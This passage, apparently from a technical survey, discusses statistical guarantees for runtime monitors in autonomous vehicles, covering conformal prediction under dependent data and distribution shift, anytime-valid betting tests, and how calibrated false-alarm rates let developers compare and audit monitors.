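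Enforcing the average too tightly can make a good monitor worse. With the settings above, the number of errors may never differ from the target by more than 181, however long the car drives. But if a perfectly calibrated monitor made independent errors 10 percent of the time, the count would typically be off by about 300 after a million checks, by chance. To stay within 181, the method has to keep changing margins that were already right. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that if the permitted deviation of the error rate after T checks shrinks no faster than 1/√T, a method can satisfy it on any data and still do about as well as ordinary conformal prediction on independent data. A stricter limit makes the error rate less steady from one moment to the next.

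### Limits that hold at every moment

*Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Chencheng Fang, 2026) proves that no method can guarantee a limited error rate for every prediction set, even after an unexpected change, if the sets are bounded and nothing is assumed about the change. The monitor has to choose its set before it sees the true value, and a sudden change can move that value outside any bounded set.

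Fang therefore limits the average error probability since the start of operation. With high probability, this average stays below the target at every moment, not just in the long run. The method adds a safety buffer to the adaptive update, which makes it more cautious at the start. A second version limits the average over a recent window, which would expose the 50 bad seconds in the example, but it needs long windows to produce informative sets. A minute contains only 240 checks, too few to estimate a 10 percent error rate precisely, so the method needs wide margins, which cause more false alarms.

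Anytime-valid tests, such as Cao and colleagues' monitor for safety certificates, limit something else. They keep the probability of even one false alarm during a run below α, no matter when the run ends. A test of this kind could also monitor the forecasts in the example. Let e be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. While the test is betting, it multiplies its evidence M after each check by

1 + (e − 0.1)

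Each error multiplies M by 1.9 and each success by 0.9. If the probability of an error is never above 10 percent, M exceeds 20 in at most 5 percent of drives. When the errors begin in heavy traffic, a test that has just started betting passes 20 after five errors, which take 1.25 seconds. The true distances arrive five checks late, which adds another 1.25 seconds, but the alarm would still come long before the adaptive margin caught up. If the test had bet throughout the quiet stretch, M would have fallen nearly to zero by then, so the test needs a rule for when to bet, like the one Cao and colleagues use.

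The limit on false alarms applies to each run separately. With α = 5 percent, a car that makes 1,000 trips could have a false alarm on about 50 of them. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted probability among the runs. For a total of 5 percent over 1,000 trips, M would have to reach 20,000 instead of 20. Because the evidence multiplies, this takes only 16 errors in a row, or four seconds, instead of five errors. The higher threshold adds more delay when the errors are less regular. The tests also don't limit misses, because they restrict only what happens while the tested condition is true.

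### What a calibrated rate is good for

Supporters of conformal methods can reply that a limit on false alarms is useful even if it doesn't limit missed detections. Developers can set it without any unfamiliar data and use it to compare monitors. In the rain test, one autoencoder setting had an alarm threshold of 156 and one SVDD setting had a threshold of 14, but these numbers are on different scales. If both monitors instead raised an alarm at p ≤ 0.01, they would have the same nominal false alarm rate, and their detection rates would show which score was better.

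A stated false-alarm rate also makes developers accountable for the threshold, because it can be checked against operating data and a raw threshold of 156 cannot. If the rate in the safety case is 1 percent and the vehicles record 3 percent, either the calibration images were unrepresentative or the conditions have changed.

To use this check, engineers must be able to tell a real deviation from chance. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, provide a test for dependent data. They ask whether intervals that should contain 90 percent of the true values are faulty if they contain only 85 percent over some period. With n calibration examples and m later ones, the standard error of the observed share is approximately

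σ × √(1/n + 1/m)

where σ grows when errors come in bursts. Suppose n and m are both 1,000. For independent data, σ is 0.3 and the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so a shortfall of 5 points is almost certainly not chance. If bursts make the variance ten times as large, the standard error is 4.2 points, and the same shortfall proves nothing. Zhai and colleagues estimate σ by dividing the calibration data into blocks and measuring how much the share varies between them. When the dependence lasts very long, the bell curve no longer applies, and they estimate the distribution from past blocks instead.

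*Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) also offers a good explanation for why conformal prediction often works on dependent data. If removing a short stretch from a series and swapping the two remaining pieces hardly changes the joint distribution, the method loses little of its guaranteed coverage. In the paper's simulations, the loss appears roughly proportional to t/n, where t is the number of steps the dependence lasts and n is the number of calibration points. For video at 20 images per second, dependence lasting one second would make t equal to 20, and with 2,040 calibration images the loss might be around one percentage point. That would be harmless for a 90 percent interval, but it could double a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

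Their result concerns one prediction at a time, so it doesn't justify multiplying ten p-values as if they were independent. It also guarantees little when conditions change between calibration and operation. Collecting fewer but independent calibration examples is safer in one respect, but a small sample makes the margin less reliable. Lin and colleagues took only one stretch from each run to set their fixed margin, which left about ten examples for the race car. With so few, one team in twenty would get a margin that fails in more than a quarter of familiar cases.

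*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for changed conditions that reweight the calibration data, update the stored errors or adapt the target level. Reweighting can restore the guarantee under a covariate shift if developers know how much more common each kind of input has become. If the ratio of rainy to dry images is ten times as high on the road as in the calibration set, each rainy calibration image counts ten times as much as a dry one. But if the calibration set contains no images of heavy rain, developers cannot give them more weight.
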